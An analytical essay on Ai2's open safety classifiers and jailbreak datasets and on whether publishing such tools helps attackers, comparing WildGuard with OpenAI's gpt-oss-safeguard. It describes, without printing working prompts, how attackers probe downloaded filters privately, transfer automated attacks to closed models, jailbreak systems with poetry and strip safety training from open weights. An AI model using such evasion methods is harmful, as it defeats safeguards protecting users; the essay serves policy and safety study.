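Ai2 treats its safety tools as part of a general policy of publishing what it uses to build models. Its undated *Research principles* page begins with "We are open first" and applies that principle to safety research. By August 2024, Ai2 was publishing Olmo's training code, logs and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), along with Dolma, a searchable collection of the text used in Olmo's initial training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a release of what Ai2 called the "entire model flow", meaning that users could trace the finished model back to its training data.

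In the August 2024 post, Ai2 said it was exploring how to add safety data to Olmo's post-training. The post also describes two datasets that go beyond jailbreaks. CoCoNot is for teaching models when not to comply, including when a harmless request asks for information the model can't provide. PolygloToxicityPrompts contains 425,000 prompts of varying toxicity in 17 languages. Ai2 presented it as a small step away from research that was mostly in English and based on European standards.

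Ai2 had also set up a Safety Committee and a Safety Review Board to review its research. The post does not say who sits on them, what standards they apply or whether they can stop a release. Outsiders can therefore examine Ai2's training data in more detail than its decisions about what is safe to publish.

### Ai2 in late 2026

Many of the people who built Olmo have left. Ali Farhadi stepped down as Ai2's chief executive in March 2026, and Peter Clark, a founding member of the institute, became interim chief executive. Bill Hilf, the board's chair, told the Seattle technology news site GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models. Hilf called the cost of open research at that scale "extraordinary" and questioned whether it was the best use of charitable money.

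Microsoft soon hired Farhadi and Hanna Hajishirzi, one of Olmo's leaders, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*. By May, at least ten former Ai2 employees had joined the company, including the core of the Olmo team, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its superintelligence team*.

Ai2's funding is also changing. Its main backer is the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that grew out of the estate plans of Ai2's late founder, Paul Allen. People familiar with the arrangements told GeekWire that the fund was replacing Ai2's overall annual funding with grants for individual proposals. They expected it to favour practical applications over open foundation models. A spokesperson for the fund said that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same".

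Ai2 had full funding for its 2026 programmes, so the new process may matter more from 2027. GeekWire reported that the fund's chief executive, Lynda Stuart, left in May, so its priorities could change again. Ai2 also has money from a five-year, $152 million project to build open models for scientific research, which the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia support.

Lambert, who had worked on Olmo's post-training, also left Ai2 in 2026. In *Farewell Ai2*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, he wrote that he had not got a large post-training project started since Olmo 3. He judged that fully open post-training recipes were about as far behind the leading developers' methods as they had ever been, and were falling further behind. This gap matters for safety research because developers teach refusals mainly in post-training, so researchers who rely on open recipes may be studying methods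 that leading companies no longer use.

Lambert still supports open models, partly because he thinks they reduce the concentration of power and counter a narrow view of safety at the frontier. He describes Ai2's best work as research infrastructure, which lets outsiders investigate questions that Ai2 doesn't have time to study.

Ai2 still trains fully open models, though its newest ones are smaller than WildGuard. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, presents five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, along with their checkpoints and training code. These are base models, without the post-training that would teach them to refuse. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from a day later, describes a fully open research agent with 4 billion parameters. Ai2 also still works on larger models. In October it released Olmo-core 3, open code for training large models that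 use only part of their network for each piece of text.

Clark was still Ai2's interim chief executive when AI Engineer described the institute in *Allen Institute for AI (Ai2); Interconnects.ai*, a conference listing from August 2026 or later.

Ai2's case for openness now has a different emphasis. In 2024 Dziri presented tools that others could use to make their models safer. In its announcement of the November 2026 releases, Ai2 emphasizes what outsiders have discovered by studying its models, and cites Goodfire's work as one example. The entries on Ai2's news page from August to November 2026 are mostly about science, climate, satellite data and model training, and none announces a new safety classifier or safety dataset.

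## Does publishing safety tools help attackers?

Someone trying to get a harmful request past a hosted filter has to send every attempt to the company that runs it, which can log the attempts, limit their number and close the account. Someone who has downloaded the filter can test versions of the request in private and send only the one that worked.

The number of attempts matters because even a good filter fails occasionally. Suppose, for illustration, that one rewording in 1,000 gets past the filter and each attempt is independent. An attacker whose account closes after 50 attempts has about a 5% chance of finding one that works. An attacker who can make 3,000 attempts in private has about a 95% chance. However, a banned attacker can open another account, and a prompt that passes the filter still has to work on the chatbot behind it.

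Nolan (2025) writes in *OpenAI's new safety tools*, a Fortune article, that having the weights also makes the search more efficient. Attackers can use software to try hundreds of thousands of prompts, and the ones that succeed sometimes work on closed models too, so the harm could reach services that don't use the published filter. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at Mila, told Fortune that publishing classifiers "can help attackers as well as defenders".

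### Classifiers, attack data and model weights

WildGuard outputs three labels, so when used as intended it does not produce instructions for causing harm. The main risk in publishing it is that attackers can practise evading it. That risk is mostly to services that use WildGuard or a filter with similar weaknesses.

Attack data can be misused more directly. WildJailbreak pairs its harmful prompts only with refusals, but someone could still send those prompts unchanged to another chatbot. WildGuardMix also contains harmful answers. About 10,500 of its harmful requests come with both a refusal and a compliant response. Han and colleagues acknowledge that WildGuardMix could inadvertently help people create harmful content.

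Ai2 also published the code for WildTeaming, which generates new jailbreaks. According to Dziri's post, it finds up to 4.5 times as many distinct successful attacks as earlier systems. That is as useful to attackers as to testers. Developers can train their models to resist the published attacks, but models without that training are left more exposed.

The weights of a capable chatbot carry a different risk, because the chatbot can write harmful text itself. Someone who downloads the weights doesn't have to get past a provider's filter.

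### The comparison with security tools

Supporters of openness often point to computer security, where people have argued for decades about publishing tools that both defenders and intruders can use. Jack Cable and Aeva Black, who worked on open-source security at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), discuss this debate in a 2024 post, *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons*. They report a "general consensus" among security specialists that the benefits to defenders outweigh the harms. One reason they give is that attackers often get such tools anyway. François and colleagues, including Dziri, quote this passage and call open AI models and tools a natural extension of the same debate.

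The comparison is weak evidence about safety classifiers. Cable and Black were writing about open-weight models in general, and they cite no study for the consensus. Software flaws are also easier to fix, because a developer can usually patch a hole that a security tool exposes. A classifier's errors are spread over countless possible wordings, and retraining it on some of them may leave others. Attackers also cannot count on obtaining the weights of a filter that a company keeps on its own servers.

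Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune that determined attackers will probably succeed with or without a published classifier, so developers might as well have open tools that stop less determined ones. His group had accidentally found a method that got past all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes Italian researchers who used poetry to get past the safety controls of 31 AI systems.

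These cases show that attackers can succeed without the filter's weights. Having the weights could still make attacks take less effort or let less skilled people carry them out.

### Do shared defences get stronger?

Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute told Fortune that sharing how defences work may cause short-term pain but produces robust defences in the long term. This requires people who find weaknesses to report them, and someone to fix them. According to The Star, some people keep new jailbreaks to themselves so that companies won't block them. Ai2 seems to have largely stopped updating WildGuard's code, so any improvements outsiders have made since probably went into other classifiers.

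Companies also use several layers of protection, so an attacker who gets past a published filter still faces the others. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse, adds guardrails around the model and monitors how people use it. "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others," its spokesperson Paruul Maheshwary told the New York Times.

The WildGuard experiments suggest that combining a filter with safety training helps, but that the two tend to miss the same attacks. The filter let through 3% of the attacks that had succeeded on a chatbot without WildJailbreak training, but 30% of the few that had succeeded on a chatbot with it. One likely reason is that the filter and the trained chatbot had both learned from WildTeaming's jailbreaks, so they may have the same weaknesses. GPT-4 judged the responses, and its errors could also account for part of the difference.

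None of these replies measures whether publication helps defenders more than attackers. Researchers could start by giving one group of testers a filter's weights and another group only hosted access, then comparing how long each group takes to bypass it. They would have to repeat the test after defenders have had time to respond, because the supporters' claim is about the long term.

### OpenAI's open-weight classifiers

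OpenAI had long offered moderation only through an API, but on 29 October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight classifiers with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The operator writes a policy in ordinary language, and the model applies it to a text and shows its reasoning. A gaming forum, for example, could ban discussion of cheating and later change the rule without retraining the model.

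OpenAI says in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that it wants feedback from researchers and safety specialists, and that developers should be able to set their own rules. It worked on the release with ROOST, an organisation that promotes open-source safety tools. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* quotes Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that safety tools "should be available for all to study, modify and reuse".

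| | WildGuard (2024) | gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Published | Published |
| Classifier's training data | Published | Not published |
| Developer's own test | Published | Main policy test is internal |
| Definition of harm | Ai2's 13 categories, learned in training | The operator's written policy |
| Output | Three labels | A decision with reasoning |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |

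OpenAI also kept Safety Reasoner, the internal classifier it uses in its products, private. ROOST overstates the release when it says everyone now has access to a moderation model currently in use, because OpenAI calls the published models an open-weight implementation of the approach behind Safety Reasoner.

The published models also perform differently from Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's production filter. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test in which a model must classify each text correctly under several policies at once. Safety Reasoner did so for 52.2% of the texts, the larger published model for 46.3% and the smaller one for 43.6%. The gap was much smaller on two public tests. The published models are therefore similar but not identical to the production filter, which limits what auditors and attackers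 can learn about it by studying them.

OpenAI does not explain in either document why it kept Safety Reasoner and the training data private. Plausible reasons include protection against attackers, commercial value, and the privacy of any user conversations in the data. OpenAI does disclose much about how it uses the tool. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out relevant content and Safety Reasoner reviews it. In some launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of the total computing power.

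The technical report also gives critics some support. In one test, a user tried to make the model say "access granted" against its standing instructions. The larger classifier resisted 72.8% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the general model from which OpenAI built it. The smaller one resisted 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9%. OpenAI argues that jailbreak resistance matters less for these models because it recommends them only for internal use. But a filter used internally still processes text from the public, including text attackers wrote to fool it. The test treated the models as chatbots, so it doesn't measure how often someone could fool them as filters.

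Some critics were less worried about attackers. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told VentureBeat that if the whole industry adopted OpenAI's standards, it would risk entrenching one view of safety. Letting operators write the policy partly addresses this concern, but they still depend on how the model interprets their words, and without the training data they can't trace why it interprets a rule as it does. Nolan also reports suspicions that OpenAI wanted to weaken Anthropic's advantage with business customers, who tend to see Claude's guardrails as stronger.

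CISA's summer 2026 guidance for federal agencies is relevant to the missing data. According to CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security*, CISA tells agencies to approach "open source" AI differently from other open-source software, because the licences don't require enough transparency to judge whether a system is trustworthy. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026) adds that agencies without enough information about a model's training should treat it as proprietary software of incomplete provenance. By that standard, an agency would treat gpt-oss-safeguard much like a closed product. WildGuard comes closer to meeting the standard, but the data behind its Mistral base model is undisclosed.

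### Filters on downloaded models

The Star reported in 2026 that people can now remove the safety training from open-weight models with very little effort. A separate filter does not solve this problem, because whoever runs a downloaded model also decides whether to run the filter.

Cable and Black distinguish between harms that the person deploying a model wants and harms that this person wants to prevent. WildGuard can help with the second kind. A school that runs its own chatbot can add WildGuard as a filter that pupils can't switch off. It offers no protection against someone who downloads a chatbot to produce propaganda, because that person will leave the filter out.

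An attacker with a suitable open-weight model has no need to practise against a filter, which weakens the objection to publishing classifiers. The objection still applies when the attacker wants something that only a closed model can do. In spring 2026, for example, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to a few organisations because of its ability to find software vulnerabilities. If a company offered a model like that more widely, filters would be among the main barriers to misuse, so attackers would gain more from having a copy of them.

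### Licences and access to WildGuard

Ai2 publishes WildGuard's weights under Apache 2.0, a licence that OpenAI describes as letting anyone use, modify and deploy a model freely. But Ai2's *Model Card for WildGuard* requires users to give their name, organisation, location, email address and intended use before downloading the weights, and to agree to use the model for research under Ai2's Responsible Use Guidelines. Ai2 then grants access automatically. On the form, Ai2 describes the release as "low risk". Ai2's *Model Card for llama2-7b-WildJailbreak* describes the same automatic access for a chatbot trained on WildJailbreak.

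The research condition is hard to reconcile with a licence that permits commercial use, and Mixpeek already sells access to WildGuard. In practice the form excludes almost nobody, so WildGuard remains open to inspection. The form gives Ai2 a record of who says they want the model, but it does little to prevent misuse because an attacker can enter false details or get a copy from someone else.

The 2024 papers describe planned access terms for the datasets, which may not be the terms in force now. Han and colleagues planned to require a terms-of-use agreement for WildGuardMix. *WildTeaming at Scale* describes a stricter plan for WildJailbreak, with a content warning and access only for researchers who gave a valid reason for needing it. If Ai2 checked those reasons, it could keep out some attackers, but it would also decide who may study the data. Such controlled access would fit poorly with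 Dziri's post, which offers the toolkit to people in industry as well as researchers.

### Has Dziri answered the objection?

Dziri does not appear to have answered the misuse objection in her own name. Her signed post does not discuss how attackers might use the release.

The ethical statement in *WildTeaming at Scale*, where Dziri is the last of eleven authors, comes closest to answering this question. They accept that WildTeaming and WildJailbreak can draw harmful responses from models, but argue that the marginal risk of publication, beyond what people could already do, is "far outweighed" by the benefits of faster safety research.

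The group does not estimate either side of that comparison. Its argument is more convincing for the tactics, which anyone could already have found in public chat logs, than for the program that combines them into new attacks.
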